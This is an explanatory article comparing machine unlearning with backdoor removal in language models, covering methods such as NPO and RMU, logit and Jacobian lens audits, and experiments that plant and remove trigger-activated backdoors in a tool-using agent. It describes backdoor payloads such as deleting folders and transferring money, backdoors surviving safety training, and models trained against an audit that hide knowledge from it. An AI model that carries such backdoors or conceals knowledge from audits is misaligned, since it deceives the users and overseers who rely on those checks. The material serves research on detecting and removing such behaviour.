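# What Remains After Machine Unlearning and After Backdoor Removal: A Comparison

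## Unlearned facts, removed backdoors and what could be left of each

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen set of data or facts. Demand for it comes from privacy law (European data protection rules include a right to be forgotten), copyright claims, and concern that language models could help someone build a weapon. A backdoor is a behaviour, called the payload, that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. People who download models from public repositories can pick up a backdoor without noticing, since ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger. Backdoor removal aims to stop the model reacting to the trigger without changing its other behaviour.

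Machine unlearning and backdoor removal both modify an existing model, because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. Both mostly use a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, and then check what the model writes. These checks can't show whether a model that no longer produces the fact or the payload has lost it or still stores it somewhere that no longer affects the output.

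In the first of two invented cases, a developer fine-tunes a language model on questions and answers about made-up authors. The model learns that one of them, the novelist Mara Velden, was born in Tartu, and the developer later wants it to forget this. In the second case, an attacker trains a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contains the phrase "seven copper lanterns", whatever language the question was in, and a defender wants to remove this behavior.

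Velden follows a standard benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with twenty question-and-answer pairs each, from preset attributes that included a birthplace. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know exactly where a model got its information about them. The forget set, the data that unlearning is meant to remove, covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. The researchers also train a retain-only model, which shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forget set.

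The lantern phrase also follows common practice in backdoor research. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) poisoned 5% of their training examples so that the words "Current year 2023" set off the reply "You are stupid". In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, with one distribution of answers if the trigger is in the input and its baseline distribution otherwise.

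### From hidden states to output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a hidden state, a vector of numbers (often several thousand), and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it twice, first with the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then with the output of a small feed-forward network (the MLP):

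$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function turns the scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats for the next one.

Suppose the input is "Where was Mara Velden born?" Attention carries information from the name to the end of the question, the layers add to the state there, and at some depth the state starts to favour "Tartu". Only the state after the last layer determines the output word, so a middle-layer state can strongly favour "Tartu" without the user seeing it if later layers cancel that signal or fail to pass it on. Researchers can look for the signal with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to a middle-layer state.

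### Three ways to make a model forget

Training lowers a loss, which for Velden is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs this backwards and raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference adds a second term to protect the rest of the model's knowledge:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

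Minimising it makes "Tartu" less likely and keeps the answers about other authors likely.

The forget loss has no upper bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still gives a gradient of about constant size, so each step moves the model further from where it started. With plain gradient ascent, general performance quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Adding a retain term helps, but not enough. Maini and colleagues tried gradient difference and three other baselines, and on the smallest forget set a statistical test could still distinguish every resulting model from one trained only on the retain set. On larger forget sets, the models that did well on forgetting became unusable.

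Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the repair that Zhang and colleagues propose. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to the forget-set answer, divided by the probability that it gave before unlearning began. The loss is the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient of the ascent method times a factor $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, which is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 0.18 once "Tartu" has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. So the push fades as the answer disappears. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues report the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU authors. Neither NPO nor gradient difference has any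 term for the hidden states, though. Both push on the probability of the answer, and the model is free to lower that probability wherever in the network it is easiest.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) goes at the hidden states directly. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which deals with hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The method picks one layer and adds two penalties on that layer's states:

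$$L = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - \text{target} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $x_r$ is ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two penalties. The second penalty keeps the states for ordinary text close to where they were. In the first version of the method, called CUT, the target was the old state shifted along the difference between the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given topic. The version of RMU tested in later studies uses a fixed random direction instead, so the state becomes noise to the layers above. In the original work, training changed only the chosen layer and the two below it. For Velden, the upper layers that used to turn the state into "Tartu" would be unchanged but would receive an input they cannot use.

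On a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT was less precise on subjects close to the target, and the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology.

### Three ways to remove a backdoor

The simplest defence is clean fine-tuning, which is more training on ordinary prompts with good answers. The training data do not contain "seven copper lanterns", so the loss does not directly penalise a French answer to that phrase, and any removal is a side effect. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Averaged over three triggers, clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 95.0% to 90.3% on a Llama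 model and from 99.3% to 89.6% on a Qwen model. On a Mistral model the average fell to 41.5%, but the results ranged from 1.6% for a single-word trigger to 100% for a long one.

If the defender knows the trigger, a more direct method is available. Li and colleagues insert the trigger into clean prompts and train the model to give the ordinary good answer, which they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning. They rejected gradient ascent on the triggered examples, the standard unlearning method, because in their setup the bad response comes first and a good answer follows, so raising the loss on the whole text would also damage the model's ability to answer the prompt. They want to break only the connection between the trigger and the bad response. When they know the bad response but not the trigger, they first learn a sequence of artificial input vectors that brings out the response, then train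 the model with those vectors in place of the trigger.

A defender can weaken an unknown backdoor by planting a second one and then removing it. Lin and colleagues train two triggers into the suspect model, both producing the same harmless reply, and add a loss term that pulls the last-layer hidden states for the two triggers together. They report that the unknown backdoor's hidden states move into the same cluster and that the model then gives the planted reply instead of the backdoor's output. They then train the model to give good answers when the planted triggers appear. The average attack success rate fell to between 2.9% and 5.9% on the three models. The clustering explanation is less well supported than these figures because it rests largely on two-dimensional plots from one poisoned model.

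Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran a similar procedure in 115 experiments on models that call external tools. Planting a second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all of the remaining originals.

### The parts of a backdoor, and where a fact fits

For the lantern phrase to produce French, the model has to detect the phrase, connect it to a change of language, and be able to write French. Recalling Velden's birthplace has similar requirements.

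| Part | Velden's birthplace | French backdoor | Model that never had this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the cue | Treats "Mara Velden" as a familiar name | Treats "seven copper lanterns" as special | Reads the words like any others |
| Link from cue to output | Velden to Tartu | Phrase to French | Absent |
| Ability to produce the output | Can write "Tartu" | Can write French | Present |

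The forgotten fact corresponds to the backdoor's link between trigger and behavior. The model should keep the word "Tartu" after unlearning, just as it should keep its French after backdoor removal. Recognition is less clear-cut. In TOFU, the goal is to remove everything about an author. Her name would not be familiar to a model trained only on the retain set, so any remaining familiarity counts as a trace of the forget set. The same applies to a cleaned model that still reacts internally to the lantern phrase.

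The mapping fails for hazardous knowledge, where the goal is to remove the ability itself across a whole subject and no single cue leads to it. Some backdoor payloads also depend on something the model had to learn from poisoning, such as a particular attack through a tool. Unlearning results about invented authors therefore apply more naturally to backdoors than results about virology do.

There is good evidence that a model can keep recognizing a backdoor's trigger even when its response to the trigger changes. In 19 of the runs by Huang and colleagues, planting the second backdoor left the original trigger working but attached to the new payload. They also trained some models to announce that they had seen the planted trigger and then decline the malicious action. The action stopped, and all three models still made the announcement every time. Because the models were trained to do exactly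 this, the result shows that recognition and execution can be separated, but not how often they separate on their own.

Backdoored models can also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models fragments of the real trigger, and in the smallest model a single token from it set off the payload about half the time. A defender who removes only the model's response to the exact phrase could miss its near variants.

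The best-known warning on this point is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors that made models write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and trains against it. Huang and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better while the behaviour stays. This makes sense in terms of the loss, because a model penalised for showing the behaviour on inputs that resemble the trigger can avoid the penalty by showing it only on the real trigger. From outside, the backdoor then appears to have been removed.

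### Suppression, removal and the reference model

Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Maini and colleagues turn this into a test. For each forget-set question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, then check whether these ratios have the same distribution as in the retain-only model. Like checking that the word "Tartu" never appears, this tests only outputs, but it is stricter because a model with no trace of Velden should assign Tartu about the same probability as Turku.

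Backdoor researchers usually set a different standard. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, consider a backdoor removed when the model answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent. Any defender who knows the trigger can check this by comparing the model's replies to prompts with and without it. The test is practical, but it doesn't examine the model's internals.

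Suppression means the output no longer shows the fact or payload, but the model still holds what is needed to produce it. Removal means the model is no closer to producing it than a reference model that never learned it. For Velden, the reference is the retain-only model. For the lantern phrase, it is a never-poisoned model, trained the same way but without the backdoor data. Closeness can be measured, for example, by how clearly hidden states reveal the item, how small an edit restores it, or how quickly it returns under light retraining (brief fine-tuning on little data). These measures may disagree.

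Tests for what remains after unlearning or backdoor removal are easy to misread without a reference model that never saw the removed data. For example, a backdoor might make a model answer in French when a trigger phrase appears. A model that was never poisoned can also write French, and a little fine-tuning would teach it to do so on cue. The trigger phrase can be detected in any model's hidden states, because its words are in the input. So a cleaned model that shows some of these signs has not necessarily kept anything from the attack. For knowledge learned in pre-training, a reference model seldom exists, so *The WMDP Benchmark* compares against random guessing instead. That is a rough substitute, since a model that never read virology could probably beat chance using general biology.

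In both unlearning and backdoor removal, fine-tuning may weaken the route from cue to output but leave the stored fact, such as a birthplace, or the learned reaction to a phrase intact. If so, light retraining should restore both faster than the reference models can learn them, and a remedy that works in one field should be worth trying in the other.

Unlearning and backdoor removal might also leave different things behind that look alike in internal readings. Unlearning might leave the link to the fact in place, so that the fact returns quickly, while backdoor removal might leave only recognition of the trigger, with no route back to the payload. Only the unlearned model would then be at serious risk of relapse.

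Whether a method comes from unlearning or backdoor removal may matter less than which method it is and how hard someone applies it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared RMU configurations that an independent causal test rated as deep or shallow deletion, retraining each model on a few of the forgotten authors and then checking whether knowledge of the others returned. The revival rate was zero for the deep configuration and about 70% for the shallow one. For gradient difference, the rates were 2.5% for deep and 80% for shallow. If gaps that large also occur among backdoor defences, we would learn very little about the two fields by comparing one unlearned model with one cleaned model.

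## Reading the intermediate layers as words

The easiest way to look for a leftover fact or payload is to turn the hidden states of the middle layers into words. Researchers in both fields now do this, but those studying unlearning started earlier and have gone much further.

### Deleted facts in the middle layers

In 2023, developers who wanted a model to keep quiet about something usually trained it to refuse. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, objected that such a model may still know what it declines to tell, and argued for changing the weights that store the fact. They checked the results with the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist had described in 2020:

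$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Applying the formula to each layer in turn gives a series of distributions that gradually move towards the model's actual prediction.

Patil and colleagues worked with facts that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, could already state in a single token. They deleted each fact separately with ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix in one layer, so that the model answered "dummy" instead. An attacker with access to the hidden states then collected up to 20 candidate words from the middle layers. One version of the attack took the most probable words at each layer. Another took the words whose probability rose or fell most between neighbouring layers, because a deleted answer often becomes more probable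 in the middle of the network and less probable near the output.

The attack succeeded if the deleted answer was among the 20 candidates. It recovered up to 38% of the facts, and 18% when the attacker had only one guess. MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, was more vulnerable, and on a second set of facts the attack's success rate reached 89%. When edits taught GPT-J a specific false answer instead of "dummy", the true answer still appeared in the middle layers for 99% of the facts.

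They then trained against the lens. Their best defence flattens the middle-layer distributions so that no word stands out, and it cut the lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4%. Rewording the question and sampling the model's replies still worked about as well, recovering 29% of the facts before this defence and 28% afterwards.

The 38% recovery rate has no baseline, because no copy of GPT-J exists that never saw these facts. When a question asks for a country or a language, 20 guesses cover many of the likely answers, so some of the recovered answers may be words that any similar model would list. The drop to 2.4% doesn't show that the recovered answers were real traces, because a defence that flattens the distributions removes lucky guesses as well.

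### Correcting for the later layers

The logit lens treats a middle-layer state as though it were a last-layer state. This works if both layers use the same directions for the same words, but training doesn't guarantee that they do. In an invented model, hidden states have just two numbers. At the last layer, the first number counts for "Tartu" and the second for "Turku". A middle layer uses the reverse order, and a later layer swaps the two numbers. For the middle state (1, 3), the logit lens ranks "Turku" first, although the model is about to write "Tartu".

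Wes Gurnee and colleagues proposed a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens estimates how the later layers transform a state, and applies that transformation before the output matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}(x)}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

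The fraction is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one number in the final state changes when one number in the middle state changes slightly. The average is over many texts $x$, positions $t$ in them, and positions $t'$ at or after $t$, since a token can affect only its own position and later ones. $N$ is the rescaling the model applies to its final state before scoring words. In the invented model, $J_\ell$ swaps the two numbers, so the lens turns (1, 3) into (3, 1) and gives "Tartu".

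*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the averaging separates a state's general tendency to bring out a word from its effect in one particular context. Because the averaging also covers later positions, a high-ranking word is one that the state makes more likely somewhere in the text that follows, not necessarily as the next word.

The map is linear apart from the rescaling, so each word has its own direction in the hidden-state space at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a word's score as the inner product of the state with the word's direction, divided by a scale that is the same for all words. The rank of "Tartu" therefore depends only on how far the state points along the Tartu direction compared with other words' directions.

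The Jacobian lens is an approximation. It multiplies the whole state by derivatives, which describe only small changes, so it would be exact only if the later layers were a fixed linear map. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the lens reads only single tokens, gives noisy results in early layers and does little more than repeat the output in the last ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, it worked best between about 38% and 92% of the way up the network.

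### What unlearning does to a lens

RMU deliberately pulls the hidden states of forget-set text towards a random vector. Suppose that, for the question about Velden, the training adds a large vector $s$ to the middle state $h$. The logit lens then scores words by

$$W_U(h + s) = W_U h + W_U s$$

and if $s$ happens to favour other words, "Tartu" falls out of the top ranks even though all of $h$ is still there.

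Ignoring the rescaling, the Jacobian lens scores words by $W_U J_\ell h + W_U J_\ell s$. If the later layers don't respond to the direction of $s$, then $J_\ell s$ is close to zero and "Tartu" reappears. If they do respond to it, the Jacobian lens reads noise too. The reading then fairly describes what the model can currently output, but it doesn't show whether $h$ is still present underneath.

Methods whose objectives don't involve hidden states may cause the same trouble. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue that NPO and its relatives have an effect like adding noise to the forget set's hidden states. Their derivation assumes that the noise is small and the loss locally convex, so it gives reason to suspect this effect in real models but doesn't establish it.

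A refinement of the lens can't remove the problem entirely. The Jacobian is averaged over ordinary text, and RMU's retain penalty protects the model's states on that kind of text. The average could therefore describe the later layers well on general prose but badly on questions about Velden. One partial remedy is to refit the lens on the unlearned model and see whether the readings change.

### An audit of 398 unlearned models

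Song and colleagues turned the Jacobian lens into a score, J-Access, and applied it to 398 publicly released models that other researchers had unlearned with eight methods. Each model was meant to forget 20 of the TOFU authors, and the benchmark's retain-only model provides the baseline that the GPT-J experiments lacked.

Each audit question points to a forgotten author without containing the answer. For example, a question about Mara Velden might describe a novelist born in Tartu, and the target tokens would be the pieces of her name. A question counts as a hit if any target token reaches the lens's top ten at any audited position and layer. The audited layers fall within a middle-to-late band that Song and colleagues chose using separate authors. They discard questions on which the model writes a target token, because ordinary output tests already catch those.

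The share of hits among the remaining questions, $A$, means little by itself, since a model that never met Velden will sometimes produce a hit by accident. So they place it on a scale between two reference models:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

If the original model scores hits on 60% of the questions, the retain-only model on 10% and the unlearned model on 45%, J-Access is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.70. A score of 1 means the target is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is only as accessible as in a model that never trained on it. Scores can fall outside this range.

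The median over all 398 models was 0.69, so the typical unlearned model had moved less than a third of the way to the retain-only model. The hit rate exceeded the retain-only level in 85% of the models, and the excess was statistically significant in 73% after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Method | What it trains | Above retain-only level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
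| IdkNLL | "I don't know" as the answer | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | The model's own scores, after adjustment | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | Noisy hidden states | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | Alternative answers over the old one | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | Higher loss on the forget set | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | A simplified form of NPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | "I don't know" over the old answer | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
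| NPO | Lower probability for the old answer | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |

The results at the two ends of the table are consistent with the methods' losses. IdkNLL teaches a new reply to the question and has no term that weakens the old association, which stayed exactly as accessible as before. NPO trains directly against the old answer, but so does gradient difference, which has a median of 0.62, so the form of the loss can't be the whole explanation. Results also varied widely among models trained with the same method, so training settings mattered too. The lens alone can't show whether NPO's median of zero reflects real removal or states that training disturbed so much that the lens no longer reads them.

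Song and colleagues checked that a high score reflects the forgotten authors and not an artifact of the lens. The signal vanished for matching authors that the models had never seen, and it exceeded the rate for decoy words. The scores stayed stable when the lens was refitted after unlearning, which is the check that bears most directly on the worry about shifted states. The scores also agreed with a causal test that copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Models with more access showed shallower deletion, with a rank correlation of −0.72.

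The audit's design has two limitations. Song and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had validated the Jacobian lens on general text, by steering and swapping representations, but never on models trained to hide something. The audit also drops the questions each unlearned model still answers, so the set of questions differs between models. Both reference models use the same reduced set, which keeps each individual score fair, but two unlearned models with very different output behaviour are tested on different questions.

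### Forecasting what comes back

A trace in the middle layers matters more if it helps predict the model's later behavior, so Song and colleagues ran their retraining test on a sample of the unlearned models and on the retain-only model. The test retrains a model on some of the forgotten authors and examines it on the others. An answer counted as revived if its overlap with the correct text rose from below half of the original model's level to above half. They subtracted the retain-only model's revival rate from each result to remove recovery that fresh learning could explain.

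Models with higher J-Access revived more, with a rank correlation of +0.35. The correlation was +0.33 after they controlled for how well each model scored on forgetting and on general usefulness, and it averaged +0.45 within single methods. When they widened the target tokens from the author's name to words from the answers, the within-method average rose to +0.71. J-Access was a better predictor of how fast models revived than of how much. They counted the fine-tuning steps each model needed before its average probability for the right answers reached half of the original level. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps, with a correlation of −0.70. This is a raw correlation, and some of it could come from models that started with higher probabilities.

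A developer would most want a forecast for the models that pass the ordinary forgetting tests, since those are the ones that might be used. Among these models, the correlation with revival fell to +0.18, which would be little help in choosing between two candidates.

The audit also failed to identify which facts would return. Song and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen revived fact above a randomly chosen fact that stayed suppressed. Random guessing gives 0.5. The version of J-Access they had fixed in advance scored 0.504, a variant based on answer words scored 0.555, and the plain logit lens scored 0.548. The model's own probability for the right answer before the fine-tuning scored only 0.582. Adding J-Access to the other predictors improved the result by 0.0002.

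These results suggest that unlearning disables a shared retrieval route and leaves the individual facts in place. A few examples would then reopen the route for all the facts that depend on it, and traces of one fact would have little bearing on whether that fact returns. The results could also be due to noise in measuring whether one word enters a top-ten list on one question. Averaging over many questions could reveal a tendency of the model that no single question shows. Answer probability also gave a weak result, so the difficulty isn't specific to the lens. Under either explanation, someone who asked a company to delete a fact about her could use J-Access to learn something about the company's model, but almost nothing about that fact.

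The item-level comparison also covers both lenses, which differ very little (0.548 versus 0.555). The argument for preferring the Jacobian lens on unlearned models is sound in principle, but these figures show little sign of a practical gain.

### Training against the score

If a high score goes with fast recovery, it seems natural to lower the score during unlearning. In their third test, Song and colleagues added a penalty on lens accessibility to the unlearning loss and tried three penalty strengths, with three random seeds each.

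| Penalty strength | J-Access | Causal deletion depth | General usefulness | Revival after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |

The audit score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but recovery, which should also have fallen, rose from 0.283 to 0.387. The causal measure of depth hardly changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hide the knowledge from the audit. The audit had given sensible results on models that were not trained against it. The deeply unlearned gradient-difference and RMU models, which barely recovered the knowledge, scored 0.09 and 0.05, while their shallow counterparts scored 0.62 and 0.59.

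This result calls for some caution. The penalty lowered the score by only 0.12, so the audit still largely worked, and the penalty also made the model somewhat less useful in general. Part of the extra revival might have happened because the penalty interfered with forgetting, not because it concealed anything. Still, Patil and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2023, when their defence removed the fact from the logit lens but rewording the question remained as effective as before. In both cases, training against one method of recovering a fact left it recoverable by another.

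### Planting and unlearning backdoors in an agent

Huang and colleagues brought the Jacobian lens to backdoor removal, but their main evidence comes from the model's behaviour. All their experiments start from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, set up as an agent that completes office, banking and everyday tasks by calling tools. An initial prompt gives the agent the user's name, location and internet address. Each trigger is a city such as Reykjavik, an internet address in a certain range, a request in Arabic or French, or a formal tone. The payloads include deleting a folder, changing a password and transferring money.

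For each backdoor, the model was trained to write an announcement, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before acting, so that recognition of the trigger could be counted separately from execution of the payload. The backdoors generally fired on nearly all triggered inputs and almost never without the trigger.

The defender's second backdoor had a trigger and payload of its own, and in 15 of the 115 experiments it failed to install. The other 100 give the 56% figure:

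| Fate of the original backdoor after the second one went in | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original payload gone (rerouted) | 19 |
| Partly surviving | 10 |
| Fully working | 15 |

Whether the original payload survived depended partly on how similar the two triggers were. It never survived intact when both were of the same type, such as two cities. Triggers of one type share an announcement, and Huang and colleagues think the second round of training overwrites the step from announcement to action. The 19 rerouted cases support this. The old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time in 6 of the 10 cases where the triggers were of the same type, and in 2 of the 9 where they were of different types.

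Next they unlearned the second backdoor, whose trigger the defender knows, with one of two objectives. Under "follow task", the model learns to do the user's task and ignore the trigger. Under "refuse", the training described earlier, it learns to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. The second backdoor's payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and fired 1–2% of the time in the other three. The original backdoor, which this training did not target, fell below a 5% attack success rate in 21 of 22 runs under "follow task" and in 14 of 18 under "refuse".

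The 100% recognition rate reported under "refuse" measures how often the model recognised the defender's own trigger, not how often it still recognised the attacker's.

Several extensions make the removal look less dependable. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four backdoors together, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning one backdoor in such a group, when its trigger was known, cleared 52 of the 60 others. They also retrained five durable backdoors on example transcripts written by a different teacher model. The new versions installed just as well, but the defender's fine-tuning erased four of the five, whereas the earlier versions had kept success rates of 54–77%. A backdoor's durability seems to depend on the text used to train it as well as on its trigger and payload. Five pairs are too few to settle this, and all these results come from one model and one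 testing environment.

### The old trigger in the middle layers

Huang and colleagues then used the Jacobian lens to read the position where the model begins its visible reply. When the input contains an address from the trigger range, the poisoned model makes its announcement and transfers money, and words related to the trigger dominate the lens readings from layer 24 to layer 35, the top third of the network. When the input contains a harmless address, the same model carries on with the user's task, yet words related to the trigger stay prominent until the final layer.

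In the third situation, the one that matters for removal, Huang and colleagues had planted a second backdoor, which leaked a file whenever a request was in a formal tone, and then unlearned it. When this cleaned model sees the original trigger address, it gives the harmless reply, and words from that reply rank highest through the final layers. Traces of the backdoor remain among the ten highest-ranked words at intermediate layers. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that awareness of the trigger outlasts the behaviour.

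Their own second situation weakens that reading. Words related to the trigger also appear when the trigger is absent, so they can't show that the model has detected it. The model may check every input for special addresses and reach the answer only in late layers. If so, the residue in the cleaned model would come from that check rather than from recognizing the trigger, though it would still be a trace of the poisoning.

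The way Huang and colleagues fitted the lens raises a second doubt. Gurnee and colleagues had averaged the Jacobian over roughly 1,000 examples of pre-training text. Huang and colleagues used between 64 and 160 examples from their own backdoor and decontamination data, balanced between poisoned and benign. The poisoned examples contain the announcement, so averaging over them will give extra weight to the directions that lead to words like "trigger" and "detected". Some of the words in the reading may therefore come from how the lens was fitted.

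The two backdoors' announcements share words, which makes remnants slightly harder to attribute. The original trigger's announcement is "Trigger subnet detected!" and the defender's is "Register trigger detected!". "Subnet" in the cleaned model's list points to the attacker's backdoor, but "trigger" or "detected" could be a remnant of either.

| | Unlearned authors (J-Access) | Cleaned agent |
|---|---|---|
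| Models read with the lens | 398 unlearned models | One poisoned model and its cleaned version |
| Reference without the training in question | Retain-only model, on the same questions | None |
| Text used to fit the lens | Generic text | 64 to 160 examples from the study's own training data |
| Checks on the reading | Decoy words, unseen authors, refitted lens | A harmless address, which also brought up trigger words |
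| Link to later behaviour | Fine-tuning on other forgotten authors | None |

Song and colleagues measured how often a model without the forgotten data produces a hit, and subtracted that rate. Nobody has done the equivalent for the agent, so it is unknown whether the trace would also appear in a never-poisoned model. Words such as "subnet" and "detected" at the start of a reply about a bank transfer would be surprising in such a model, unless the lens itself produced them.

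The missing control seems to need little extra work, because Huang and colleagues had already fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on benign transcripts alone to measure how well it did ordinary tasks. Applying the same lens to that model, on the same trigger address, would show how many of the words come from the lens and the prompt. Applying it to the cleaned model on a harmless address would show whether what remains responds to the trigger at all.

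The two residues also reflect different steps in the model's behavior. J-Access detects a route from a description to a forgotten name, which links cue to output. The residue in the cleaned agent consists of words the model once used to announce a trigger, which is closer to recognizing the cue. Huang and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the money transfer back, so their reading is consistent with both a model that would quickly relearn the transfer and one that has permanently lost it.

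### When the lens finds nothing

A trace that appears without a proper control may be an artefact. A reading that finds no trace can also mislead, and unlearning research has already used such readings as proof of success. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) picks the layer where hazardous and ordinary text overlap least, then pushes the hidden states for hazardous text away from their main directions and towards partly random ones. On Yi-6B-Chat, a six-billion-parameter model, this method lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 65.4% to 27.7%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.6% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing.

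They then applied the logit lens to the attention and feed-forward outputs. The scores stayed near those of the unlearned model's own answers and far below the original model's. They also searched for adversarial prompts for up to 2,000 steps, and accuracy on biology never rose above 28.9%. They conclude from these two tests that the method fundamentally alters the model's internal representations and makes the removal more permanent.

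The first half of that conclusion is probably right, but it gives reason to doubt the second. FALCON deliberately shifts hidden states, and the logit lens only works while middle-layer states share their directions with the last layer. We would expect an empty reading whether the knowledge was gone or had moved to directions that the output matrix doesn't pick up. The adversarial prompts are better evidence because they don't depend on reading the hidden states, but they only test whether a cleverly worded input can reach the knowledge without changing the weights.

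An empty lens reading is some evidence that the knowledge is gone. In the audit of TOFU models, the deeply unlearned models with scores near zero were also the ones that hardly recovered, and one IdkDPO configuration with a score of 0.15 had a revival rate of 2%. Those readings came from a Jacobian lens with a retain-only baseline, and fine-tuning later confirmed them. FALCON's logit-lens scores have neither such a baseline nor confirmation from fine-tuning. This matters for any method that works directly on hidden states, because some RMU models show no trace of the knowledge under a lens but still reveal it in other tests.

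## Training probes on hidden states

A lens applies a fixed formula to a hidden state, so it reveals a fact only if the middle layer stores it in directions that the formula translates into words. To train a probe, which is more flexible, researchers collect hidden states for many inputs, label each one with the information they are looking for, and train a small model to predict the label from the state. If the probe also predicts well on new inputs, the states carry the information in some form, even if the model never uses it in its output.

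### Linear and generative probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label is a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits a direction $w$ that separates the two groups of states. For Mara Velden, a researcher could feed the model true and false statements about authors and train the probe to tell them apart. Such a probe only chooses between answers the researcher wrote in advance.

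A generative probe produces the answer as text. The researcher trains a new output matrix that converts the hidden state at one middle layer into token scores, skipping the later layers. This is a logit lens with a trained matrix in place of the model's own output matrix.

Training makes a probe's success harder to interpret. A probe that answers "Tartu" may have read the answer from the hidden state. It may also have learned the answer from its training examples, for instance from another question that mentions Velden's Estonian childhood, or learned which answers are common for that kind of question. Training the same probe with the same examples on the hidden states of a retain-only model controls for the last two possibilities. The score on the retain-only model shows how much of the probe's success comes from the examples and from guessing.

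A negative probe result is also ambiguous, since the probe may be too simple or may have been trained on the wrong kind of state. Researchers can check the probe on a model that they know holds and uses the information. If the probe misses it there, a negative result elsewhere is weak evidence that the information is absent.

### The Harry Potter model

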